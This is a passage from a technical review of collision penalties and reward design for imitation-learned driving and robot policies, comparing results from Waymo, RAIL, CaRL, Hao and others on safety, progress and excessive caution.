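In the hardest group, BC-SAC had over 38% fewer failures than MGAIL, which is the paper's headline result, and 55% fewer than behaviour cloning, the method to which the researchers added the reward. The penalty also seems to have reduced the errors it was meant to prevent. When the researchers sorted 40 failures from each method by cause, sideswipes and other small clipping collisions made up 16 of MGAIL's failures and 8 of BC-SAC's.

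Training on harder data, without any penalty, reduced failures about as much as adding the penalty did. MGAIL trained on all the segments failed in 7.28% of the hardest ones, and training it on the hardest tenth instead cut that rate by 42%. For behaviour cloning, the same change cut the rate by 41% from 9.74%. Combining harder data with the penalty gave the lowest failure rate, but a designer who has not yet tried harder data should not attribute the whole improvement to the penalty.

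Over all segments, the penalty does not seem worthwhile. BC-SAC failed slightly more often than MGAIL, a difference within the variation between training runs, and covered nine percentage points less of the route. The paper says that its method improves safety "without compromising on human-like behavior". This is fair as a comparison with SAC, which swerved and accelerated abruptly, while BC-SAC's steering and acceleration resembled the human recordings. But it is hard to reconcile with the progress results, since a car that covers 88 metres where a human covers 100 is driving noticeably more slowly. In a separate test, adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with no major rise in failures.

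A collision penalty may also make a learner more cautious when the training data is hard. BC-SAC's progress was 95.3% after training on all segments, 87.6% after training on the hardest 10% and 75.0% after training on the hardest 1%. Behaviour cloning's progress fell only from 99.0% to 94.1% over the same range. BC-SAC probably lost more because a car in hard segments is close to other vehicles more of the time, so the penalty contributes more to each update. The evidence is weak, though, because BC-SAC's progress after training on the hardest 1% had a standard deviation of 17 points across runs.

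Selecting hard segments works best with a large pool. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2023) tried it in *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* with 465 highway recordings of 20 seconds each. They trained a model that already had a collision penalty, giving extra weight to recordings in which an imitation-only model had crashed or left the road. The collision rate in a separate set of dangerous test scenes went from 9.6% to 9.0%, a change well within the margin of error. The hardest tenth of Waymo's 6.4 million training segments was far larger than this entire collection.

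### Synthetic near-collisions

If the recordings lack dangerous moments, a designer can create some by altering recorded paths, as Bansal and colleagues did. They moved the middle of a path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car's heading by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve that returned to the original end point. They deliberately kept the altered paths that ran into other vehicles or off the road. They also added a collision loss, which measured how much the car's predicted position overlapped with other objects.

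The altered paths and the collision loss depend on each other. Without the altered paths, the network soon learns to predict positions close to the recorded ones, which never involve a collision, so the collision loss has almost nothing to correct. The altered paths alone show the network how to get back on course, but they don't penalize collisions.

Bansal and colleagues tested versions of their network in 20 simulated approaches to a parked car. The version trained with altered paths alone hit the car in about half of them. Adding the collision loss and other losses for bad driving barely helped while imitation kept its full weight, and halving that weight did not fix the problem. In the version that succeeded, they switched off the imitation losses for a random half of the training examples, and it collided in 10% of the approaches. In this experiment, altered paths therefore did not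 replace the penalty, and the penalty worked only when the researchers switched off the imitation losses for some examples.

A second test suggests a drawback. In 20 approaches to a slower car, some versions of the network braked to a standstill and stayed there. The version that did best with the parked car was instead too aggressive, and in two approaches it grazed the road edge while trying to get round the slow car. With 20 runs per test, a difference of one or two runs means little, but the two tests together show that counting collisions with parked cars is not enough.

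Zhang and colleagues went further and generated whole scenes. Safety engineers wrote 25 families of dangerous situations, such as sudden cut-ins and hard braking, and a program produced 333 scenes from them, half for training and half for testing. No human had driven these scenes, so the model could learn from them only through the reward. The reward was −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, either of which ended the run, and 0 otherwise. For the ordinary highway recordings, the model drove every car in simulation, and the training program measured how far each car ended up from where the human had been.

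| Training signal | Collisions, ordinary traffic | Collisions, dangerous scenes | Position error after 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.89% | 12.13% | 4.98 m |
| Reward only | 0.23% | 4.26% | 56.92 m |
| Both, trained on ordinary traffic | 0.38% | 9.60% | 5.05 m |
| Both, trained on ordinary and generated scenes | 0.38% | 3.61% | 5.16 m |

When the model trained only on ordinary traffic, the penalty more than halved collisions in ordinary traffic. In the dangerous scenes, it lowered the collision rate from 12.1% to 9.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. Training with the generated scenes lowered that rate to 3.6%, so the penalty was much more useful when the simulator put the car in many situations where it could crash. The improvement also held in 84 scenes from families the model had never trained on, where 5.0% of cars collided, compared with 11.8% with imitation alone.

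None of this made the model much less human-like. Its position error rose from 4.98 to 5.16 metres, an increase smaller than the uncertainty of either figure. (Elsewhere the paper gives the imitation-only error as 4.50 metres, which would make the rise significant. But 4.50 is also its figure for behaviour cloning, so this may be a copying mistake.) As an independent check, Zhang and colleagues used each model to simulate traffic, trained a motion predictor on the result and tested the predictor on real recordings. The predictor's error was 1.58 metres when trained on traffic from the combined model, 1.75 from imitation alone and 15.42 from the reward alone.

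The reward-only model was clearly too cautious. Nearly all of its 57-metre error lay along the direction of travel, equivalent to driving about 41 km/h slower than the human for the whole five seconds. According to the paper, the policy "naively decelerates" to avoid infractions. Adding a reward for keeping to the speed limit reduced the error to 21 metres, but collisions in ordinary traffic rose to 1.5%.

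The researchers also built their own version of Waymo's method, behaviour cloning plus the reward. It was almost as slow as the reward-only model, with an error of 47 metres. They argue that cloning guides the car only in situations the human recorded, so once the car drifts away from these, the penalty is the only signal left. The imitation term in their own method keeps pulling the car back towards the human's path wherever it is. If they are right, adding a penalty is riskier with plain cloning than with imitation that lets the learner drive during training. Waymo's BC-SAC lost far less progress than the researchers' version of it, perhaps because its demonstrations covered many more situations.

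### More careful demonstrators

A designer could also record drivers who leave more room, but this would not directly remove many crashes, because most of an imitator's crashes come from its own errors. In *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024), a driver trained with behaviour cloning for the Waymax simulator collided in 22% of scenes, while the recorded humans collided in under 1%.

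Careful demonstrators could still help indirectly. If the human passes parked cars with a metre to spare, an imitator that drifts by half a metre still gets past. Such demonstrators would also spend less time in penalised states, so a penalty added later would conflict less with imitation. But the imitator would also copy their lower speed, and drivers who never get into tight spots leave no recordings of how to get out of them. None of the experiments described here varied how careful the demonstrators were, so the size of these effects is unknown.

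### Measuring whether the traffic still looks human

The best evidence that a penalty can make driving more human comes from the experiment that Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran alongside their RAIL theorem. They took scenes from recordings of US Highway 101 in California, replaced 100 cars in each scene with copies of one learned policy, and simulated 20 seconds of traffic. Their baseline, PS-GAIL, is adversarial imitation with one policy shared by all the cars and no added penalty. As expected, RAIL's penalties made collisions, off-road driving and hard braking rarer. RAIL also came closer than PS-GAIL to the human data on position, lane offset, speed, lane changes, the time gap to the car in front and the overall distribution of speeds. These measures matter more for detecting excessive caution, because a crawling policy would probably leave long time gaps and drive at low speeds too often.

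A plausible explanation is that imitation alone was doing badly. Frequent collisions and emergency braking are unlike human traffic, so a penalty that removes them can bring everything else closer to the recordings. The size of the improvement is hard to assess because the paper presents it in graphs, without collision rates in the text. For each setting, the researchers trained three policies and kept the best, so we can learn little from the comparison about how often a single training run produces an overly cautious policy.

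Koeberle, Sabatini and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the trade off between human driving imitation and safety*, found a sharper conflict at a roundabout. Their learner controlled only the car's speed along a fixed path, so it could not swerve. The reward was −2 for a collision plus a small bonus for speed. They tested each driver in 128 recorded scenes of 15 seconds, first with the other cars replaying their recorded movements and then with simple rule-based drivers that could react.

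| Driver | Collisions, replayed traffic | Collisions, reactive traffic | Average position error over 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial imitation (GAIL) | 40% | 78% | 4.66 m |
| Reward only | 17% | 40% | 8.13 m |
| Equal sum of the two rewards | 32% | 77% | 6.11 m |
| MOPPO, trained in replayed traffic | 28% | 66% | 4.60 m |
| MOPPO, trained in both kinds of traffic | 10% | 32% | 4.65 m |

In replayed traffic, adding the two rewards together led to fewer collisions than imitation alone but a larger error. In reactive traffic, it had almost no effect on collisions. MOPPO, the researchers' own method, computes separate policy updates for the two rewards. When the updates conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other. This reduced collisions to 28% without increasing the error. Training in both kinds of traffic further reduced collisions to 10%, but Koeberle and colleagues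 never tried this with imitation alone, so the penalty may explain only part of that further drop.

Their collision counts also show a problem with replayed traffic. A recorded car cannot brake for a learner that drives more slowly than the human did. With the equal sum of rewards, frontal collisions fell from 30% of scenes to 10%, but scenes with only non-frontal collisions rose from 10% to 22%. This could mean that the learner slows down and the replayed traffic runs into it, or that it hurries into the path of other cars. The paper has no measure of progress that could distinguish the two.

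Waymo's results point towards slowing, since its simulator also replays traffic. In 15 of the 40 BC-SAC failures that the researchers classified, a replayed vehicle hit the learned car after the learned car had left its recorded path, compared with 6 of 40 for MGAIL. One illustrated example shows the reward-only driver slowing in an intersection until the car behind hits it. The collision rate in replayed traffic therefore partly measures excessive caution, and a safer driver may not score better because the rate includes crashes that a real driver behind it would have avoided.

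### When the demonstrator could see more

Sometimes the learner should be more cautious than the demonstrator. Grislain and colleagues give the example of a car in fog that imitates recordings made in clear weather. The recorded speed was safe for someone who could see far ahead, but not for the learner, and the recordings don't show what to do instead. They call this mismatch in perception an "imitation gap", which is different from the gap $g$ in the loss.

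Experiments in Waymax tested whether a penalty helps when the learner's view is restricted. In some settings the learner saw only a few metres around the car, and in others its position was noisy or other vehicles disappeared at random. The experiments compared behaviour cloning alone with cloning plus a reward of −1 for each time step spent in a collision and −1 for each step off the road. The cloning loss had a weight of 1 and the reward's loss a weight of 0.05. Each learner trained on about 153,000 scenes and was tested on about 44,000.

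The penalty brought small gains. With the learner's view unrestricted, the share of scenes with a collision fell from 22.2% to 21.2%, and the share in which the car left the road fell from 7.8% to 6.7%. When the learner could see only four metres in every direction, the off-road share fell from 7.2% to 4.3%, but the collision share stayed the same. In the most restricted setting, a forward cone four metres long, the share of time steps spent in a collision fell from 5.7% to 3.7%. The share of scenes with a collision fell only from 25.2% to 24.7%, so the penalty mostly shortened or delayed collisions.

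The penalised car often braked hard when something came into view, while human drivers saw it earlier and braked smoothly. Hard braking may be sensible for a car that sees only four metres ahead. Comparing the car with the human drivers cannot show whether it brakes too much, because they could see farther. A fairer comparison would be with the best possible driver who has the same restricted view. Grislain and colleagues could compute this standard in a small maze, where they knew the true reward, but not for driving. They also do not report how much progress the car made, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from driving less.

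### When a penalty is worth adding

The crash rates in these experiments, which date from 2018 to 2024, are a poor guide to how often a current imitator would crash. Some newer driving systems, such as those of Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) and Sisask and colleagues (2026), learn by reinforcement without human demonstrations, so they cannot show how much a penalty weakens imitation. A designer therefore has to measure the imitation-only crash rate on their own system. Before measuring it, they should try training on harder data and using a method that lets the learner practise in simulation. The measurement should come from rollouts in which the policy drives by itself.

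If the imitator crashes about as rarely as the humans it copies, a penalty can add little in ordinary traffic, and testing whether it helps takes many runs. Detecting a drop in crash rate from 0.6% to 0.3%, with a difference of twice the standard error, takes about 4,000 runs of each policy. The case for a penalty is stronger if the imitator crashes much more often than the humans did, or if it copes badly with rare situations that the designer cares about.

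The learner also has to experience crashes in training for the penalty to teach it anything. If the designer can generate dangerous scenes with traffic that reacts, the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty can remove most of the imitator's crashes in those scenes while making its driving only slightly less humanlike. If the traffic is only replayed, the learner cannot find out how other drivers would respond to it, and using short scenes only partly reduces this problem. Without a simulator, the designer can still train on altered recordings with a collision loss, but Bansal and colleagues needed a good deal of adjustment to make this work.

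A designer who cannot measure lost progress should not add a collision penalty yet, because a fall in collisions may just mean that the car is driving less. In Waymo's figures, BC-SAC had 23% fewer failures than behaviour cloning over all segments. Dividing each failure rate by route progress, to approximate failures per distance travelled, shrinks the reduction to 14%.

How much lost progress is acceptable depends on what the policy is for. The models built by Bhattacharyya, Koeberle, Zhang and their colleagues are meant to simulate human traffic, so driving more slowly than humans is an error that would mislead anyone testing a self-driving car against them. The designer of a car that will carry passengers may accept somewhat slower journeys for fewer crashes, and should decide how much slower before seeing the results.

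## Choosing the form of the penalty

Two penalties with the same weight can produce very different driving, because the outcome also depends on when the penalty applies, what happens after a crash and whether the car is rewarded for moving.

### Penalising the event or the approach to it

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried two forms of penalty in RAIL. Their *binary penalty* applies only once something has gone wrong:

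$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } d_c = 0 \\ R & \text{if } d_{\text{road}} \le -0.1 \\ R/2 & \text{if } a \le -3 \end{cases}$$

Here $d_c$ is the distance to the nearest vehicle and $d_{\text{road}}$ the distance to the nearest road edge, both in metres, with $d_{\text{road}}$ negative once the car is off the road. The acceleration $a$ is in m/s², and the last line penalises hard braking. If several lines apply, only the largest penalty counts. The binary form gives no warning of a collision, because a car incurs no penalty whether it misses another by a centimetre or by two metres.

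Their *smooth penalty* starts earlier. It rises linearly from 0 to $R$ within half a metre of the road edge, and from 0 to $R/2$ as braking increases from 2 to 3 m/s². The collision line stays binary. If the full $R$ applies at the edge itself, a car 0.3 m from the edge incurs

$$R \cdot \frac{0.5 - 0.3}{0.5} = 0.4R$$

at every step. (The paper's wording also allows the ramp to end 10 cm beyond the edge, where the binary penalty begins, which would make it $R/3$.) RAIL's simulations run for 20 seconds at ten steps a second. A car that holds this position throughout therefore accumulates $80R$ before discounting, as much as it would for eight seconds off the road, although it never leaves the road. Under the binary penalty it would accumulate nothing.

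Because a graded warning applies at every step, its total also depends on speed. Suppose a designer uses the same ramp for the gap to a parked van, and passing the van means driving 10 metres with 0.3 m to spare. At 5 m/s this takes 20 steps, for a total penalty of $8R$. At 1 m/s it takes 100 steps, for a total of $40R$. The warning thus penalises a slow, careful pass five times as heavily as a fast one. Waiting a metre behind the van incurs no penalty, so the learner can minimise its total by not passing.

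The braking penalty can also encourage caution. An emergency stop from 20 m/s at 6 m/s² takes about 33 steps and incurs a total penalty of roughly $17R$, while a collision incurs $R$ for each step that the vehicles touch. Under these two penalties alone, a brief collision is penalized less than the stop that would prevent it. A policy can avoid both penalties by leaving such a long gap that it never needs to brake hard, and only the imitation signal discourages this.

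RAIL's results nevertheless favour the smooth form, because policies trained with it followed the recorded drivers' position, lane offset and speed more closely than those trained with the binary form. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the form, since each form used the value of $R$ that had worked best for it, and the smooth form's was half as large. The highway setting probably helped the smooth form too. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has almost a metre on each side, so the half-metre ramp would rarely penalise normal driving. On a narrow street, it would do so all the time.

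A designer can check this before training by applying the proposed penalty to the recordings and adding up the penalties the human drivers would have incurred. If the total is substantial, the warning zone covers behaviour that the agent is supposed to copy. Narrowing the zone or curving the ramp helps. Squaring the ramp, for example, reduces the penalty at 0.3 m from $0.4R$ to $0.16R$ and leaves the penalty at the edge unchanged.

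### What a warning can do that a larger penalty cannot

The best case for a graded warning comes from a robot arm. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations, to reach a target behind two pillars. The arm received no information about the pillars' size, and their positions drifted slightly. Touching a pillar cost 0.2 per step, and each step cost a further 0.05, which favoured short paths. The warning term, an *artificial potential field*, was

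$$1.5 \left(\frac{0.08 - d}{0.08}\right)^2$$

per step whenever the horizontal distance $d$ to a pillar's surface was below 0.08 m.

Without the warning, the arm learned to pass only 9.6 mm from the pillars, because its reward included a penalty for each step and nothing that favoured a wider gap. With the warning, it passed 47.9 mm away. Hao then tested the trained arms on thicker pillars. As the radius grew from 30 to 55 mm, the share of runs that reached the target without a collision fell from 92.5% to 9.5% without the warning, but only from 94.3% to 89.4% with it. Multiplying the collision penalty by 25 left the clearance at about 10 mm, and multiplying it by 50 raised the clearance to 17 mm, with large differences between training runs. Increasing the collision penalty is an unreliable way to obtain a margin because the penalty does not distinguish between near misses and wide ones.

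The margin had a price even at the chosen weight. Paths became 19% longer, and at the end of training the arm reached 93.5% of targets, against 99.0% without the warning. Most of its failures were at the far edge of the target area. Hao also varied the weight, with ten training runs for each setting:

| Weight of the warning | Clearance | Path length | Safe success, original pillars | Safe success, thickest pillars |
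|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 25.0 mm | 0.52 m | 91.0% | 51.8% |
| 1.5 | 46.5 mm | 0.58 m | 95.2% | 89.8% |
| 3.0 | 67.8 mm | 0.76 m | 55.6% | 54.4% |

Doubling the weight to 3.0 almost eliminated collisions, but three of the ten arms reached the target in at most 8% of runs. A designer who looked only at collisions would have chosen this setting. The experiment used a fixed layout and no imitation signal, so its numbers do not carry over to driving, but it shows that a warning can improve a policy at one weight and stop some arms from learning the task at twice that weight.

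### After a collision

A simulator also needs a rule for what happens after a crash, and this rule changes the effective penalty for crashing. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* compares three settings in GPUDrive, its driving simulator: the car carries on, stops where it is, or disappears.

If the car carries on after a collision, it can incur several penalties in one run, which makes the value estimates too pessimistic, as described earlier. Suppose an untrained car hits something four times per run and reaches its goal in 5% of runs. With the paper's reward and penalty, the expected total is $0.05 \times 1 - 4 \times 0.75 = -2.95$ for driving and 0 for standing still.

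If the car disappears at its first collision, with no penalty, its total reward cannot fall below 0, so a car that reaches the goal in even 1% of runs does better on average than one that stands still. This still discourages crashes, but only if there is a reward for reaching the goal, because a crashed car loses its chance of earning it. That loss is tiny while the car rarely reaches the goal and grows as it improves, much like a penalty weight that rises during training, but with no schedule to tune.

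Cornelisse and colleagues point out that if crashed cars are removed, most vanish within ten steps early in training, so the simulator spends much of its time on resets and the policy gets little practice with later parts of the drive. Stopping cars where they crash is the most realistic rule, but then other cars must learn to drive around the wrecks. The researchers let cars continue after a crash, and their final agents reached 99.8% of goals in 10,000 new scenes, with collisions and departures from the road totalling less than 0.8%. Letting cars continue therefore doesn't necessarily make them freeze. The researchers report no experiment comparing the three rules.

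Ending the run after a collision can also cause the opposite problem. In Hao's preliminary experiments, which did this, the arm trained without the warning term learned to collide every time. Hao does not analyse the cause, but the reward may explain it. At every step, the arm loses its distance to the target plus the step cost. If it hovers 0.3 m from the target, it loses 0.35 per step, or about 22 in discounted terms over a full run of 100 steps. If the preliminary runs used the same collision penalty of 0.2, an arm that had not yet learned to reach the target could avoid nearly all of this loss by crashing at once. Training would then have got stuck on crashing even though reaching the target was much better, with an average total reward of about 3.3 for trained arms. For the main experiments, Hao let the arm pass through the pillars and continue.

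### The sign of the imitation reward

In adversarial imitation, the critic's reward can have the same side effect. Kostrikov and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show that common formulas for this reward favour long runs or short ones regardless of how well the agent imitates. The critic's output $D$, which is high for behaviour typical of the agent, can become a reward in several ways:

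| Critic's output $D$ | $-\log D$ | $\log(1-D)$ | $\log(1-D) - \log D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (like the demonstrator) | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 (indistinguishable) | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 (unlike the demonstrator) | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |

The reward $-\log D$ is always positive, so if a crash ends the run, the learner loses the reward from all later steps. This loss acts as an implicit collision penalty, as it does with InfoGAIL's constant reward for each step. With $D = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the implicit penalty is $0.69/0.01 = 69$. Adding an explicit penalty of 50 raises the total penalty for a crash from 69 to 119.

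A parked car also collects this survival bonus. If the critic gives it an output of 0.9, it earns 0.105 per step, or 10.5 in total. A car that drives with $D = 0.5$ and crashes with probability $h$ at each step earns

$$\frac{0.69}{1 - 0.99(1-h)},$$

which falls below 10.5 only if $h$ exceeds about 5.6%, or one crash every 18 steps. So the bonus alone makes parking attractive only to a very poor driver. An explicit collision penalty lowers that threshold. With an extra penalty of 50 per crash, the numerator becomes $0.69 - 50h$, and parking wins once the car crashes more than about once in 103 steps.

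The reward $\log(1-D)$ is always negative, so an agent can avoid further negative reward by crashing and ending the run. At $D = 0.5$, driving forever gives a discounted total of −69, so crashing immediately is better unless the explicit penalty exceeds 69. A designer who sees the car crash on purpose may raise the penalty, even though the problem is the sign of the imitation reward. The difference between $\log(1-D)$ and $\log D$ can be positive or negative, and it is zero when the critic cannot tell the agent from the demonstrator. Using it as the reward removes the bias toward ending the run at $D = 0.5$, but not at other values of $D$.

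The Wasserstein critics in InfoGAIL and RAIL have a less visible version of the problem. Each critic's objective is the difference between two average scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged. But the constant also adds to the policy's reward at every step. If crashes end the run, the constant's sign, which is arbitrary, determines whether the car gains by surviving or by crashing early.

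Giving every run the same length removes the bias, because a constant then adds the same amount to every total. Kostrikov and colleagues instead treat the time after a run ends as a separate state, which the critic scores like any other. If none of the demonstrator's runs ends in a crash, the critic can learn that the state after a crash occurs only in the agent's runs and score it accordingly. The penalty for ending a run then depends on the demonstrations rather than on the formula's sign.

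### Rewarding progress

When the only hand-written reward is a penalty, the highest possible total is 0, and a car can get it by standing still, as long as nothing hits it. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about the reward in *Imitation Is Not Enough*. According to *CaRL*, Waymo's car learned to drive only because it also imitated people and because replayed traffic crashes into a car that stands still. The second reason doesn't apply when the traffic reacts to the car.

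Ending a run when the car gets stuck does not solve this. *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) compares its driving agent with others, including two trained only with a binary collision penalty. Each run ends if the car collides, strays more than 3 metres from its lane or stays below 1 km/h for 90 seconds. Under a penalty-only reward, a car that stays parked for the full 90 seconds loses nothing, because its total reward is still 0. The time limit saves computing time, but it gives the car a reason to move only if moving earns a reward.

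The usual remedy is to add a reward for progress. In the earlier example with three ways to drive behind a slower car, let normal following earn a progress bonus of $b$, slow driving half of it and stopping none. At $r = 50$, the total costs are

$$\text{following: } 2.6 - b, \qquad \text{slow driving: } 1.1 - 0.5b, \qquad \text{stopping: } 1.0.$$

Slow driving beats stopping once $b$ exceeds 0.2, but normal following beats slow driving only once $b$ exceeds 3. A progress bonus between these values therefore gets the car moving but leaves it too cautious. A bonus large enough to restore normal driving is also large compared with the imitation gap, so it could encourage the car to drive faster than the demonstrator.

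Adding more terms gives an agent more ways to earn reward without driving. Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, an earlier agent for the CARLA driving simulator. Roach receives separate rewards for suitable speed, position and heading. At a red light the suitable speed is zero, so a car that waits there collects the full speed reward without any risk. Early in training, the agent learned to stay still when the light turned green and wait for the next red. In most training runs it eventually stopped doing this, but the final agents still slowed down when approaching green lights.

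CaRL's own reward multiplies where Roach's adds. At each step it is

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_i - T,$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completed during that step. Each $p_i$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that falls below 1 when the car breaks a softer rule. Speeding, for example, reduces its factor from 1 to 0 as the excess grows from 0 to 8 km/h, and being on course to hit something within a second halves the reward. Collisions and other serious faults end the run. $T$ is an additional penalty of 1 for collisions and for running red lights, and 0 otherwise.

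A stationary car gets no reward under this formula, however well it keeps to its lane, because zero progress times any factor is zero. Multiplying also limits how much reward a warning can remove. If driving close to a parked van halves the reward over 10 metres, the car loses the equivalent of 5 metres of progress and then continues along the route. If it waits behind the van, it loses the reward for the whole remaining route. The additive ramp could subtract more reward than the car would get for completing the route.

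The final penalty $T$ has to stay small for the same reason. CaRL's training routes in CARLA are 1 km long, so one percent of a route is 10 metres. Leaving aside discounting and the soft penalties, with $T = 1$ a car that drives more than 10 metres before crashing does better than one that never moves. With $T = 50$ it would have to drive half a kilometre first, which an untrained policy would almost never manage. CaRL also ends the run when the car has not exceeded 0.1 m/s for more than 90 seconds. Here the rule does discourage standing still, because the car loses the progress it could still have made.

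Even this reward leaves a small incentive to wait. In CARLA, the factor for a near-collision lasts 500 steps, or 50 seconds, and the car can still drive the rest of the route afterward. Without discounting, a car could stand still until the factor expired and then collect the full reward for the rest of the route. With CaRL's discount factor of 0.99, waiting helps only if the remaining penalty and the remaining drive are both shorter than 69 steps, about seven seconds. In the nuPlan benchmark, whose runs last 15 seconds, the factor applies until the run ends, so waiting gains nothing.

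Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rewards using CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for infractions. They varied the mini-batch size, the number of samples that each policy update averages over:

| Reward | Score, mini-batch of 256 | Score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (added terms) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL (multiplied terms) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

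With larger mini-batches, the Roach agents got stuck standing still on many routes, which earned the position and heading rewards but lost part of the speed reward. The researchers suggest that averaging over more samples smooths the updates and makes such a local optimum harder to escape. The CaRL reward did worse with small mini-batches because it gives the learner less guidance. It improved greatly with larger ones, and after 300 million training samples and some changes to the network and its inputs, the score reached 64. The score resembles the CaRL reward by design, so the comparison partly shows that agents do well at what they train on, but the Roach agents' drop to a score of 2 is a failure on any measure.

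Added terms can work when the simulation keeps the car from standing still. For nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues also trained a version that adds its rewards for speed, comfort and distance from collisions to the reward for progress. With twice as much training data, its score in reactive traffic rose from 90.6 to 93.1. In nuPlan the car starts at the speed of the recorded human driver, so it has to drive, and in replayed traffic a stationary car may get hit. Both conditions hold less in CARLA, where this kind of reward made the agent worse in preliminary tests because a stationary car earned the full reward for speed, comfort and distance.

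DriveMind's reward falls between the two designs. It multiplies scores for speed, lane position, heading and stability, so a zero for any of them makes the product zero. But it also adds other terms, including one for how closely an image of the scene matches a description of an ideal situation, such as "no collisions occur". A parked car on an empty road might score well on that term. The agent still drove, averaging 19.4 km/h and completing 98% of its routes in the town where it had trained, so the added terms did not dominate there.

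### Warnings that leave the best policy unchanged

A badly designed progress reward can also be exploited. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. They rewarded it for moving closer to the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles near its starting point. It earned reward on the half of each lap that approached the goal and lost none on the other half.

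Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give the general remedy. The designer assigns every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and adds the reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. This is *potential-based shaping*. Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of these rewards is

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \big(\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big).$$

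Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses to

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the run continues indefinitely and the potentials are bounded, the first part vanishes and $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policy does not change.

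For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, the bicycle loses as much by moving away from the goal as it gains by approaching it, so each lap adds up to zero. With discounting, a bicycle standing 20 metres from the goal collects $(0.99 - 1) \times (-20) = 0.2$ at every step. This doesn't favour standing still, because over an unlimited run the discounted rewards add up to 20, the same total that every other policy gets from that starting point.

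If a crash ends a run early at $s_T$, the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ depends on where and when the car crashed, which can change the best policy. Setting the potential to zero once a run has ended removes this term.

Hao's reward contains a progress term like the bicycle's, which rewards every reduction in the distance to the target but doesn't penalize an increase. In his setup, the arm can't exploit this by moving away and back, because that takes at least two steps, which incur 0.10 in time penalties, and earns at most about 0.09 in progress reward. Removing the term also made little difference to his results. A designer can test any progress reward the same way, by checking whether any loop earns more in progress reward than it loses in time penalties.

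A collision warning can take the potential-based form too. Let $\Phi(s)$ be minus the value of RAIL's ramp, so that it is $-0.4R$ at 0.3 m from the road edge and 0 beyond 0.5 m. When the car moves to 0.3 m from the edge, it receives a penalty of about $0.4R$. It then receives a reward of $0.004R$ for each step it stays there and $0.4R$ when it leaves. The discounted sum over the visit is exactly zero, whereas the ordinary ramp would give a total penalty of $80R$ before discounting for a 200-step visit. The learner still receives a signal before it reaches the edge, which can help it learn sooner what leads to an accident.

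The guarantee also holds when the critic changes during training. For any given critic, the shaping adds the same constant to every policy's total reward, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The guarantee doesn't cover how training reaches that policy. A learner with poor value estimates may still react to the penalty for entering a narrow gap before it has learned about the offsetting reward for leaving, so a large potential can slow exploration even though it cannot create a bad optimum.

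The same property limits what shaping can do. A penalty for the collision itself is only useful if it changes which policy is best, so it cannot be a difference of potentials. Neither can a warning meant to make the agent keep a wider margin than it otherwise would. Hao notes that his field changes the best policy by construction. A potential-based version might have taught the arm to avoid the pillars sooner, but the best path would still have run right along their surface. If the agent should be as careful as its demonstrator, a collision penalty preceded by a potential-based warning is less likely to make it too cautious than an ordinary ramp. A designer who wants the agent to be more careful than the demonstrator needs the ordinary ramp or something like it, and has to decide how much extra caution to accept.

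## Setting the penalty's weight

The penalty weight sets how much extra caution the training rewards, but its effect depends on the scale of the imitation signal. Multiplying both the imitation signal and the penalty by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, because every policy's total grows tenfold. Multiplying only the imitation signal by ten makes a penalty weight of 50 act like a weight of 5. In the earlier example with three ways to drive behind another car, stopping would then become the best policy above a weight of 400 instead of 40.

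### The critic's changing scale

The size of a Wasserstein critic's scores depends on how tightly the designer constrains the network, for example by clipping its weights as InfoGAIL does. If the critic has three layers of weights, no constant terms, and units that only replace negative values with zero, doubling the clipping limit multiplies the largest score difference it can produce by $2^3 = 8$. A designer who doubled the limit to steady the training could therefore cut the collision penalty's weight relative to imitation to an eighth without changing the penalty itself.

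The scale also changes during training. At first the agent imitates the demonstrator poorly, so the critic gives the two very different scores. As the agent improves, the scores tend to converge, and a fixed penalty gains weight relative to imitation.

Li, Vlastelica and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations*, dealt with this problem on a four-legged robot called Solo 8. They carried the robot by hand through leaps, backflips and other motions, and recorded how its body moved. A Wasserstein critic then compared the simulated robot's motion with the recordings. The researchers also needed hand-written terms to keep the joints steady, and the critic's arbitrary scale made these hard to balance against imitation, even though they had restrained the critic's network. Their method, WASABI, therefore normalises the critic's output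 $D$, which in their version is high for motion like the recordings:

$$r^{\text{imitation}} = \frac{D - \hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}.$$

Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the output. The imitation reward keeps a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1 throughout training, so a penalty of 10 is about ten standard deviations.

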